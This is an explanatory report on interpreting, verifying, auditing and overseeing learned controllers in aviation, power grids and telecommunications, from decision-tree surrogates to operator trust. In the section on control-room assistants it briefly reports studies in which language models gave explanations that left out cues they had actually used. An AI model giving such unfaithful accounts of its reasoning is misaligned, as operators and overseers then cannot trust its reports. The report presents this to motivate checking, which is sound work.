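The learned spoiler controller's score is ReLU(a + b − 1) + ReLU(c) − 0.5, where a and b show whether each leg carries weight (1 if it does, 0 if not) and c is the wheel speed in knots divided by 100. The reference is an aircraft in flight with its wheels still, which scores −0.5. Putting weight on both legs raises the score by 1, to 0.5. SHAP averages each leg's contribution over the two orders in which the legs can be switched. The first leg switched adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each leg gets an average of 0.5.

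| Situation | Score | Credit to left leg | Credit to right leg | Credit to wheel speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on both legs, wheels stopped | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Weight on left leg only, wheels stopped | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No weight on either leg, wheels at 60 knots | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The first row is exactly right for that landing. The other two rows show that one leg alone would not add half a point and that wheel speed does matter. An engineer who read only the first row might get both of these wrong.

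A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would reverse a decision. In the third case, the spoilers would have stayed down at 50 knots or less. This explanation is more useful than the credit of 0.6, because an engineer who knows the requirement will notice that 50 should be 72. But someone first has to ask about a speed in the faulty range.

Attribution can still help with narrower questions. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool called Metis and applies it to RouteNet, a learned program that routes traffic. Metis scores each link in a route by how much the overall result depends on it. If operators have to reroute traffic, they can divert it from the old route at a link with a low score. Choosing by score gave the faster of two alternatives in 72 per cent of 750 comparisons, and most of the errors were in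 close comparisons.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers also study what the units inside a network compute. They can train a simple formula, called a probe, to predict a known quantity from the units' values, or change a unit's value and see whether the action changes. For example, the first unit in the spoiler network is ReLU(a + b − 1). Setting it to 0 when both legs are loaded lowers the score from 0.5 to −0.5 and keeps the spoilers down, which supports reading the unit as "both legs carry weight".

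Most published work of this kind on controllers is about games. In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network that steers a mouse through a maze towards cheese. They found eleven groups of units that track the cheese's position, and could partly redirect the mouse by changing them. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues used probes to predict the later moves of a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They changed those moves by changing the network's internal values.

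This is good evidence that a network can contain quantities people recognise, but it is far from enough for assurance. The mouse could be only partly controlled, and finding a unit that tracks wheel speed would not show that the spoilers rise at the wrong speed. Meng and colleagues argue that network operators want simple rules that connect inputs to outputs and have little use for details about units.

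### Training a decision tree to imitate the network

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "are the wheels turning faster than 72 knots?", and ends in a leaf that gives the action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, describe an algorithm called VIPER that trains a tree as a surrogate policy for a network:

1. Run the network in a simulator and record each state and the action the network takes.
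2. Draw a training set from these records, favouring states in which a wrong action would cost the most.
3. Fit a decision tree to the training set.
4. Run the tree in the simulator, label each new state with the action the network would have taken, and add these to the records.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the tree that performs best in tests.

Step 4 matters because an imperfect tree drifts into states the network never visited, so the original records do not show how to recover from them.

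The weight in step 2 is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect if the controller takes action a in state s and then follows the network, the minimum is over all actions, and V(s) is the total if it follows the network from the start. Suppose a voltage controller has three possible actions. On a quiet afternoon they are worth 100, 99 and 98, so the weight is 2. Shortly before a voltage collapse they are worth 100, 40 and 0, so the weight is 100, and VIPER draws that state 50 times as often.

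The weighting keeps trees small. VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) to play the video game Pong perfectly. DAGGER, an earlier method that does not use the weights, needed 7,967.

Decision trees are also easier to verify than neural networks. For five states in Pong, Bastani and colleagues computed how far the measurements could change before the tree changed its action. This took under three seconds per state. Reluplex, a verifier for neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. The comparison somewhat overstates the trees' advantage, because Reluplex checked a separately trained network and verifiers have since become much faster.

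A 31-node decision tree, trained to imitate a neural network, played 50 perfect test games in a simplified version of Pong. A solver then found that the paddle could oscillate and miss if the ball started near the edge of the screen. The network did not make this mistake, so the imitation introduced it. Bastani and colleagues added one question at the top of the tree to choose a safer action in those states, and proved that the repaired tree never loses. An engineer can't make such a local repair by editing a network's weights.

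### Decision trees for data networks

Meng and colleagues used Metis to convert two controllers into decision trees. Pensieve is the video controller that diffRL checked, and AuTO schedules traffic in data centres. Their method resembles VIPER but adds pruning, which removes the branches that contribute least to accuracy. Pensieve's tree had up to 1,000 leaves before pruning. The table compares Pensieve's tree with those that Bastani and colleagues trained.

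| Task | Leaves in the tree | Performance compared with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 2 | Equal |
| Simplified Pong | 16 | Equal |
| Pong | 385 | Equal |
| Pensieve | 200 | Less than 0.6% worse |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 4,879 | About 4% worse |

AuTO's tree performed within 2 per cent of its network. Metis's trees also matched the networks' decisions better than LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple formula around one input. LIME and a related method made 1.2 to 1.7 times as many mistakes as the trees.

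The first decisions in Pensieve's tree depend on the bit rate of the previous piece of video, which existing hand-written rules did not emphasise. After seeing this, the researchers redesigned the network to give that input more direct influence, and the network's score for viewing quality rose by 5.1 per cent.

Pensieve also has a flaw that carried over to its tree. On a steady connection of 3 megabits per second, the best bit rate is always 2.85 megabits per second. Pensieve chose it 0.4 per cent of the time and otherwise switched between 1.85 and 4.3. Others had already reported this, and Meng and colleagues noticed it by counting the chosen bit rates, not by reading the tree. The tree did make the flaw easier to fix. They added more examples of the rarely chosen bit rates and fitted a new tree, which scored about 1 per cent better than the network. Converting a network into a tree takes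 less than 40 seconds, while retraining a network can take days.

Soundrarajan and colleagues use decision trees to predict which slice a user belongs to from the user's bit rate, packet count and buffer, rather than to imitate the radio-slicing agent. The operator already knows the correct slice, so a wrong prediction may mean that traffic has changed, that the agent is treating the user unusually, or just that the tree made an error.

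The guesses were right 82 per cent of the time for the agent rewarded for a high bit rate and 91 per cent for the one rewarded for a short buffer. These figures do not measure how often the trees would divide the capacity as the agent does. If the check ran at every decision, an error rate of 18 per cent would raise an alarm for each user about every 1.4 seconds, so operators would have to watch for changes in the alarm rate. Soundrarajan and colleagues do not report the size of the trees. They trained the checker with XGBoost, which normally adds up the outputs of many trees, so it is harder to read than a single tree. They describe the checker as a check on consistency, without formal guarantees.

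### Fidelity and size

Fidelity is the share of states in which a tree chooses the same action as the network. If the tree serves only as an explanation, the network still makes the decisions. A proof about the tree would then not cover the network, and the explanation is wrong wherever the two differ. A controller that acts every 250 milliseconds makes 345,600 decisions a day. At 99 per cent fidelity, the tree would explain 3,456 of them wrongly, perhaps mostly in rare conditions with few training examples.

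If engineers deploy the tree instead of the network, how closely it matches the network no longer matters, only how well it performs. A tree can also use far fewer resources. On a connection of 1.2 megabits per second, Pensieve's network adds 9.4 seconds to a web page's loading time, compared with 0.06 seconds for its tree.

The tree also has to be small enough to read. A tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 leaves. An investigator can trace any one decision by following at most ten questions, but a reviewer who spends a minute on each leaf needs 17 hours to check them all. The half-cheetah tree would take 81 hours, and few people could keep its overall behaviour in mind.

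*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls deep VIPER trees explainable but not interpretable, because people cannot work through the calculations themselves. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance, so some of their size is avoidable.

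Trees also grow because each question normally compares one input with a fixed threshold. The rule "brake if the distance is less than twice the speed" fits on one line of code, but a tree has to approximate its sloping boundary with a staircase, and every step adds a leaf. To be readable, a tree also needs questions about meaningful quantities. The Pong tree used the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, and would have been unreadable if its questions had been about pixels. Meng and colleagues add that an ordinary tree cannot faithfully represent a network with internal memory.

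### Formulas and programs

Engineers can avoid the staircase by searching for a formula or a program instead of a tree. In symbolic regression, a computer tries combinations of arithmetic operations to find a short formula that fits the data or earns a high reward. It might recover u = −x/2 from recordings of the voltage controller that halves its error each second. In 2021, Mikel Landajuela and colleagues reported short formulas that on average outperformed seven reinforcement-learning methods on eight standard control tasks.

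Program synthesis starts from a formal specification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes it as generating programs that are correct by construction. As with a proof, the guarantee covers only what the specification states.

Language models can now write controllers from a plain-language description, but their first attempts are unreliable. *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller* (2026) lists syntax errors, crashes and safety violations in such code, and uses repeated testing and repair to remove them. In *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), a language model repeatedly revised a population of programs for landing a simulated spacecraft. A 59-line program landed safely 70 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for a neural network trained by a common method. Neural networks, however, earned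 a higher average reward.

In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) tried a more industrial task, rolling hot steel. A mill squeezes a slab thinner over several passes, and the controller chooses the reduction, waiting time and speed for each pass. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote controllers in Python and revised them using detailed results from a simulator.

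The best controller scored 55.5 on the eight test jobs used in the search, compared with 41.0 for a hand-written controller that the researchers deliberately kept simple. On a wider set of 81 jobs, its average error in the final temperature was 7.7 degrees, while the hand-written controller's was 38.8. But it exceeded the machine's force or torque limits 13 times, and the hand-written controller did so 4 times.

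An automatic audit proved key safety properties for all 174 controllers from the study, but the best controller stalled under some conditions it had not met in the search. The audit did not reveal this because its specifications covered the chosen actions, not the resulting forces or whether the job made progress. Siboni and colleagues conclude that specifications for controllers must also cover progress, as the dial-tone requirement does for telephone exchanges.

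### Controllers that come with proofs

A language model can also write the proof. In Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, the model proposes a controller together with a Lyapunov function or barrier certificate, both as explicit formulas. The process has four further steps:

1. A program lists the conditions that the formulas must meet.
2. A quick test on sampled states looks for violations. If it finds one, the model has to try again.
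3. Solvers get 30 seconds to prove each condition that they can handle.
4. For the remaining conditions, the model writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step.

In one example, a system with two variables starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a circle of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed the controls

u₁ = −x₁ / (1 + x₁²) and u₂ = −x₂ / (1 + x₂²)

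which push both variables back towards zero, and claimed that the system never leaves the circle of radius 1 around the origin. That circle does not touch the unsafe one. Solvers proved that the controls stay within their limits, that the system starts inside the safe circle and that every unsafe state lies outside it. They could not prove in time that the system always moves inwards when it reaches the safe circle's edge, because the equations contain a cosine. Lean accepted the model's third attempt at a proof.

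LLM2Cert verified certificates for 81 of 105 problems, compared with 63 when the model got only one attempt and no feedback. Solvers alone left 22 of those 81 unresolved. The model can make mistakes without invalidating the result, because the checkers reject faulty proofs. Engineers still have to trust the solvers, the equations of motion and the definition of the unsafe region. Cao and colleagues assembled the test problems themselves, and only 25 of the problems have five or more variables.

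The language model is used only before such a controller goes into service. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, also covers language models that help control a system during operation, and finds that guarantees weaken as these models take on more of the control. It rates arrangements highest when the model only adjusts a certified controller's settings within fixed bounds.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is trying to extend machine-checked proofs to much larger systems through its *Safeguarded AI* programme, which has a budget of £59 million, according to the programme's page. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. An archived funding call on the page listed energy and telecommunications networks among the possible uses.

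The programme has since moved away from those uses. ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning and put the money into general tools for modelling and proof. It did so because many of the planned capabilities would probably arrive soon anyway, according to an interview it published (ARIA, 2025). ARIA also dropped a second funding call for systems that combine software with physical equipment, though projects from the first call continue.

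*Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, puts cybersecurity first and leaves control of energy, transport and telecommunications until the tools mature. Since the programme ends in 2027, it may not produce a verified grid controller. Ammann, the programme's director, accepts that it may be infeasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, and favours learned certificates that a small program can check. She expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to read carefully.

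### Whether readability costs performance

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. An explanation can't match the original model everywhere, she points out, because if it did, nobody would need the original. She also argues that readable models need not be less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful quantities, many models often perform about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. In one of her examples, a model with a few short rules predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again about as accurately as a complicated commercial tool.

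Her main examples are single predictions, but a controller's errors can build up. The half-cheetah tree supports the opposing view because it performs worse than the network and is still too large to read. The 59-line landing program also earned a lower average reward than neural networks, although it landed safely more often than the network it was compared with.

Simple policies can be hard to find even when they exist. On the cart-and-pole task, a method that trained a tree without a finished network to imitate averaged only 104 points out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs. VIPER, which trains a tree to imitate a network, reached 200 with a tree that tests a single condition. Meng and colleagues also report that trees trained from scratch rarely match those converted from networks. A network can therefore be worth training even if engineers never deploy it, because they can use it to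 train a tree.

For controllers with a few meaningful inputs, the evidence mostly supports Rudin's position. Pensieve's network improved on earlier rules by 14 per cent, and the decision tree derived from it keeps about 13 points of that gain. A reviewer could check the tree's 200 leaves in an afternoon. A developer who prefers the network should have to show that the extra point justifies using a controller that is harder to read. This argument does not apply to a camera system that recognises runways, because its inputs are pixels.

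## What operators can understand and correct

Design engineers may have months to study a controller, but a pilot or grid dispatcher may have only seconds or minutes to decide whether to trust it, and can't use a decision tree with 200 leaves in that time. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) note in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* that EASA distinguishes explanations for developers, for the people who use a system in operation, and for those who oversee and maintain it afterwards.

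Operators need to predict a controller more than they need to know how it works inside. Suppose a learned controller regulates a region's voltage, and the dispatcher sees the voltage falling. If the dispatcher raises it when the controller is about to do the same, the voltage will overshoot. If the controller stops acting below a certain voltage, the dispatcher has to know that beforehand. The dispatcher also has to know when a meter has failed, because the controller may go on using the last reading.

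### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how automation can make an operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when something unusual happens.

Taking over from an automatic system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, but one who has spent years watching a screen may make it oscillate, and then can't tell whether a fault or the corrections are the cause. The operator also needs an up-to-date understanding of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge observed that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop one. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act without that understanding.

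Experiments on vigilance showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. At FirstEnergy in 2003, nobody noticed. Making operators write down readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

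A good controller can also hide a developing fault. If failing equipment slowly drags down the voltage at a substation, a controller may compensate by drawing more support from a nearby generator. The voltage looks normal until the generator reaches its limit, and then the voltage falls with little warning. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to check for unusual corrections as well as unusual readings, and to fail obviously.

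Bainbridge's argument about judgement matters most for learned controllers. Engineers often install a computer because it decides better than a person, using more data in less time. If the two disagree, it is unclear why the person should overrule the computer. She concluded that if operators must check decisions in detail, the computer should use methods they can follow, at a pace they can follow, even when this is less efficient. She based the argument on earlier studies and did not test the whole of it in an experiment, but later accidents fit it well.

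### Mode confusion and Air France 447

Mode confusion occurs when an operator believes an automatic system is in a different mode from the one it is in. On early Airbus A320s, pilots used the same knob to set a descent as an angle or as a vertical speed. The display showed an angle of 3.3 degrees, roughly 800 feet a minute on a normal approach, as "−3.3" and a vertical speed of 3,300 feet a minute as "−33". In January 1992, an Air Inter A320 descended into a ridge near Strasbourg at about 3,300 feet a minute, and 87 people died. Investigators could not be certain why, but one likely explanation is that the crew meant to set an angle. Airbus later changed the display to show all four digits of the vertical speed.

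Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. The French investigation agency BEA reconstructs the 4 minutes and 23 seconds between the first fault and the impact in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and one of the two copilots raised the nose until the wings stalled, losing much of their lift.

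| What had happened | What the crew saw or heard |
|---|---|
| The computers rejected the inconsistent airspeeds | Messages about the consequences, such as the autopilot disconnecting, but none that named the cause |
| The flight controls changed to a mode in which the aircraft could stall | "PROT LOST", although some protections still worked |
| The flight director, which shows the pilot where to point the nose, came back in a different mode | Green guidance bars that vanished and reappeared, with the new mode given only in a line of text |
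| The measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, so the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid | The stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled |
| The pilot lowered the nose and the readings became valid again | The stall warning restarted |

The pilot had a stall warning and guidance bars that indicated nose-up, and the investigators think he probably followed the bars. At least twice when the warning came back on, he pulled the nose up, which silenced it. The captain returned from his rest about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the warning was starting and stopping, which made the situation harder for him to diagnose.

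The crew also made mistakes that the automation did not force on them. They recognised that they had lost their airspeed readings but did not begin the procedure for that fault, which includes switching off the flight directors. In earlier cases of the same fault, no crew had strayed far from its flight path. But those crews often doubted the stall warning too, and the BEA concluded that other crews would probably fail to react to it. The copilots on this flight had practised approaching a stall only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming.

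Engineers had written all of this logic and could explain every rule in it, so users may not understand a controller even when its designers do. Replacing a neural network with a readable surrogate policy would not by itself have helped this crew. They needed a display showing that the airspeed was unreliable, that the aircraft was stalled, and which protections remained.

### Air traffic controllers and automated advice

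No system in service makes air traffic controllers' decisions for them, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). Existing tools predict flight paths and flag conflicts, so researchers have to test automated decisions in simulators.

Carvell and colleagues gave two prototype agents the practical examination that NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, sets for trainees. One agent, Hawk, follows rules drawn from interviews with experts. The other, Falcon, uses an optimisation program to plan every aircraft's route. The two differ in how easily a person can follow them, though neither is a learned controller.

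Instructors watched each agent handle three half-hour exercises. Falcon always kept aircraft at least 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart, yet it failed on safety. Trainees learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if they give no more. For example, a controller can let an aircraft climb to 1,000 feet below another and hold it there. An agent might instead let it climb all the way and plan to turn it two minutes later. Both plans can work in a simulation, but under the second, a person who takes over before the turn has to resolve a conflict. After its developers revised it, Hawk passed in planning, coordination and controlling technique, but failed on safety again.

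These grades involve judgement. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs by agents and trainees, and the average correlation between their rankings was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. The instructors agreed as much on the agents as on the trainees.

Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to think aloud while they watched the same two agents. The display marked the other aircraft that each agent had taken into account, and for Falcon it also drew the planned routes. This helped controllers find mistakes. For example, Hawk had treated one aircraft catching up with another at 12 knots, or 1 nautical mile every five minutes, as a risk. The controllers judged this too slow to matter.

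Controllers generally found Hawk easier to understand. Falcon showed complete plans, but one comment was "it is a lot to interpret". Controllers' trust fell when an agent repeatedly failed to act early, even though they could see what it was doing. This drop in trust is a good result for an explanation, since both agents performed below the standard of a competent controller. The findings are preliminary. Procter and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part, and they did not measure workload or count the errors that controllers missed.

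Air traffic controllers may also reject good advice because it differs from their own habits. In a 2016 experiment by Carl Westin and colleagues, 16 controllers received advice that supposedly came from automation. Some of it was their own earlier solutions in disguise, and some was a colleague's. The controllers accepted their own solutions more often than the colleague's, but still rejected their own about a quarter of the time. Acceptance is therefore a poor measure of whether advice is correct.

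Some explanations suit developers better than controllers. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a display that replays each conflict and shows the strategy the agent chose and the resulting change of plan. The display is meant for training and post-exercise reviews, when an instructor can pause and go back through the decisions.

Mehmeti and colleagues trained a learned agent to steer one simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone, and explained it with a saliency map. The agent scores each possible action, and the map shows how strongly each input affects the highest score. It does not show why one action scored higher than another. Suppose turning left scores 50 and turning right scores 49, and a small change in position adds 10 to both. Position would look very important on the map, but the agent would still turn left. Mehmeti and colleagues did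 not test the map on human controllers, who would learn more from seeing the planned route.

### When the automation misses something

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) studied what people do when automation fails to act. In the study, 204 students controlled simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. The automation resolved conflicts itself for half of the students, while for the rest it only highlighted pairs of aircraft that might conflict and left the students to decide what to do. In both groups it missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts.

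Students who had been making the decisions themselves resolved the missed conflicts faster. An earlier review of many experiments similarly found that more automation reduces workload and improves routine performance but makes people worse at taking over. Students in both groups resolved fewer missed conflicts when their workload or fatigue rose.

The experiment probably understates the problem for a reliable system. It produced a failure every 15 minutes on average, so the students had regular reminders to stay alert that an operator who sees one failure a year would not have. But professional controllers are more skilled than students and might recover faster.

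Students resolved more of the missed conflicts when they trusted the automation more than usual, but in an earlier experiment by the same team, rising trust had slowed people down. Designers therefore cannot assume that raising trust makes operators better or worse at catching errors.

### Which explanations improve decisions

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, ran two experiments in which students steered a simulated ship to avoid a collision. A computer advised them to turn left or right, and its advice was correct in 28 of 32 cases. In a previous study with a similar aid, students had followed the advice 71 per cent of the time. They passed the other ship at less than half the distance when they ignored the advice.

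In the first new experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the aid's advice was based on safety, efficiency and the rules for passing other ships. They followed the advice more often and steered more safely than participants in the previous study. However, the researchers had also added the passing rules to the aid since that study, so the improvement may come partly from advice that looked more sensible.

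In the second experiment, with 56 students, some also saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation. Seeing the confidence did not improve their trust, their use of the advice or their steering. Students followed the aid less on hard problems, where it made more mistakes and they trusted it less. In both experiments, people's stated trust in the aid was only weakly related to how often they followed it.

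Explanation had more favourable results in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, an experiment on managing uncrewed vehicles. People who saw more of the reasoning behind the automation's advice were better at telling good advice from bad, made correct decisions faster and reported a lower workload. They also trusted the system more. Here too, showing people the automation's confidence as well did not make them more accurate.

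An explanation can also persuade people without helping them. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested explanations of AI answers on tasks such as judging the tone of reviews and solving law-school entrance questions. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Those tasks differ greatly from control-room work, but the finding suggests that tests with operators should at least include wrong advice and count how often operators reject it, because satisfaction and trust can both rise while operators accept wrong advice.

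### Language-model assistants in the control room

A language model can condense many alarms into a short account of what happened. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, introduce eGridGPT, an assistant that the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory developed for grid control rooms. They propose combining it with a digital twin, a simulation that follows the real grid, and with a display that adapts to the operator's question. They warn of false answers and call for rigorous testing and human oversight.

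The assistant's explanation may not match the calculation behind its advice. In the earlier example of three parallel lines, the operator has to cut the flow from 900 to 350 megawatts (MW) after line A trips, in case line B fails too.

Suppose the assistant correctly recommends a reduction to 350 MW but wrongly gives an overload on B as the reason. An operator who believed this might stop at 880 MW, when B carries 587 MW and looks safe because it is rated for 600 MW. If B then failed, C would have to carry all 880 MW, but it is rated for only 350 MW.

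Software can compare every number in the assistant's account with the output of the power-flow program, but checking a reason requires another calculation. In this example, the software could raise B's rating in the grid model to 700 MW and run the analysis again. The answer would still be 350 MW, so B's rating cannot be the reason. Such checks are possible when the assistant calls an established analysis program, as Argonne's GridMind does. If the assistant produces the advice by itself, there is no separate calculation to compare it with.

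Research on language models gives good reason to run these checks. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that when the company's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged doing so only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may behave differently, but an operator cannot judge whether an explanation is accurate by how fluent it is.

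Writing about earlier computer displays, Bainbridge warned that operators might remember less about a plant if the computer presented everything so clearly that they did not have to think, and that they might struggle if the display failed in an emergency. She thought it sensible to show the main readings on directly wired instruments and leave the details to software. The same concerns apply to language models, and the equivalent precaution is to keep the ordinary alarm list and network diagram on screen and make operators practise without the assistant.

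### Whether a person can stay in charge

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants humans to remain the sole decision-makers in aviation, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. EASA's classification of AI systems allows more automation. At Level 3A the system acts and a person can override it, while at Level 3B nobody can override it. EASA also wants operators to understand a system's limits so that they can intervene safely.

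The right to override a controller is of little use without time to exercise it. In the earlier example of a run-time guard, a line's loading could rise by 1 percentage point a minute, detection took 1 minute and the fallback took 5. If a person has to take over and needs 15 minutes to understand the state of the grid, the warning must come at

100 − 1 × (1 + 15 + 5) = 79 per cent

of the line's rating. If the line normally runs at 85 per cent, any warning at that level would already be too late. The operator would have to follow the grid continuously, or an automatic fallback would have to hold it steady while the operator catches up. On Air France 447, the aircraft left its safe range of flight within a minute of the autopilot disconnecting.

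Staff time also limits how much operators can check. According to OATI's figures, CAISO's analysts spend nearly five minutes on each outage request. If they checked every recommendation from the agents that thoroughly, they would save no time. Even at one minute each, a day's 500 or so requests would take more than eight hours. Staff could review only the requests that the agents flag, but they would miss any fault that the agents missed. Fully checking a random sample of the unflagged requests would at least let them estimate how often that happens.

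Operators can also lose skills when they rely on automation. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display and recognising instrument failures. These results qualify Bainbridge's warning about manual skill but support her warning about diagnosis, the task that automation leaves to people.

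Learned systems may have a similar effect. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on clinics in Poland that had introduced an AI tool to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the tool, doctors found growths in 28 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused part of the drop.

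Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise in a simulator if that is impractical. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so the training has to teach general ways of diagnosing problems. It also has to include surprise, which was missing from the Air France pilots' stall exercises. As automation improves, operators need more practice to prepare for rarer events.

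No amount of training would let a person approve each action of the fastest controllers. The radio-slicing agent, for example, makes 14,400 decisions an hour. An operator can still set the limits it must stay within, monitor the service customers receive and switch the network back to a conventional scheduler. A telecommunications company that claims to have a human in charge of such an agent should be able to show how long that switch takes and when its staff last practised it.

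## Audit, change control and investigation after a failure

Auditors and accident investigators have to rely on a controller's records because, unlike operators, they cannot watch it at work. Auditors use the records to check how engineers built and changed the controller, and investigators use them to work out what it did before a failure.

### What an auditor can ask for

| Question | Rule-based controller | Learned controller |
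|---|---|---|
| What exactly is running? | Version of the source code, and the settings | Version of the surrounding software, and a checksum of the weights |
| Where does its behaviour come from? | Requirements and change requests | Versions of the training data, training code, reward and random starting values |
| Why did someone approve it? | Test records linked to requirements | Evaluation results for that exact version |
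| What did it do? | Log of alarms, commands and trips | Every input and output, precise enough to replay a decision |

A checksum is a short number computed from a file. Changing a single weight in a network's file changes its checksum, so an auditor can compare checksums to confirm that the network in service is the one that was approved.

For a relay, a simple event log is often enough. If it shows ten times the pickup current and a trip after 0.30 seconds, an engineer can check the delay against the published curve. A learned controller has no such curve, so the engineer has to rerun the network on the same inputs, and small rounding errors can change the result. With no weight on either leg, the learned spoiler controller raises the spoilers above 50 knots. At 50.3 knots, its score is 0.003 and the spoilers rise. If the log rounds the speed to 50, the replayed score is zero and the spoilers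 stay down. An investigator might then look for a nonexistent wiring fault.

The log must also include the contents of any internal memory, and the random numbers if the controller sometimes chooses at random. Storage is a minor problem for controllers with few inputs. If the radio-slicing agent reads nine numbers of four bytes each, its 345,600 decisions a day produce about 12 megabytes of input. But a camera that takes 30 uncompressed pictures a second, at 6 megabytes each, produces about 650 gigabytes an hour. Compression saves space, but a network may respond differently to a compressed picture.

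An auditor who has the weights can replay decisions without the training data, but needs the data to find out where a fault came from, for example by removing a suspect batch, retraining and checking whether the fault disappears. Even with the same data and starting values, rounding differences can make the retrained network slightly different from the original.

### One altered threshold and one retraining

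Suppose a hand-written spoiler rule contains a typing error, 50 knots instead of 72, and the learned controller has the same fault. Engineers would correct the written rule as follows:

1. A change request states that 50 should be 72.
2. An engineer follows the trace links from that number to the wheel-speed requirement and its tests.
3. The engineer changes the number, and a reviewer reads the one-line difference.
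4. Testers rerun the linked tests and add cases at 71 and 73 knots.

The rule itself shows that the change affects only cases where the wheels are turning at between 50 and 72 knots and at least one leg is unloaded.

The learned controller has no single number to correct. Its developers add two training examples with both legs unloaded, labelled "stay down" at 71 knots and "extend" at 73, and train the network again. Suppose the result is

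h₁ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(c + 0.3a)

score = h₁ + h₂ − 0.72

The new network gets the eight old examples and the two new ones right, and with both legs unloaded its threshold is now 72 knots. But with weight on the left leg only, the threshold has fallen to 42 knots. At 45 knots there, the old network correctly kept the spoilers down, with a score of −0.05, while the new one raises them, with a score of 0.03.

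Here two of eleven parameters changed, and a careful reviewer might ask why the left leg now affects h₂. Retraining an ACAS Xu network can change all 13,305 parameters, and nobody can read the new values and list the requirements they affect.

Changes to rules can also have unexpected effects. Optus shortened one timer to help one model of phone, and the new setting contributed to failed emergency calls on other models. Trace links show which software requirements a change affects, but someone still has to work out how the change affects the rest of the system.

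### Approving a new version

Developers use a regression set, a fixed collection of cases that includes every past failure, to check that a new version still handles what the old one did. They need to compare results case by case, because an operator who sees only the totals would miss new errors. If the old version made 100 errors in a million cases and the new version makes 60, the new version may have corrected 70 errors and introduced 30.

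A regression set contains only cases that somebody chose to keep, so developers can also run both versions over the whole operating range and list every disagreement. For the spoilers, four combinations of loaded legs and every whole speed from 0 to 200 knots make 804 cases. The two networks disagree in 52. In 44 of these, the new network corrects the original fault, and the other 8 show the new fault on the left leg. In another 22 cases, with weight on the left leg and the wheels at 51 to 72 knots, both networks wrongly raise the spoilers, so the list omits them. Developers have to find such shared errors by testing against the requirements.

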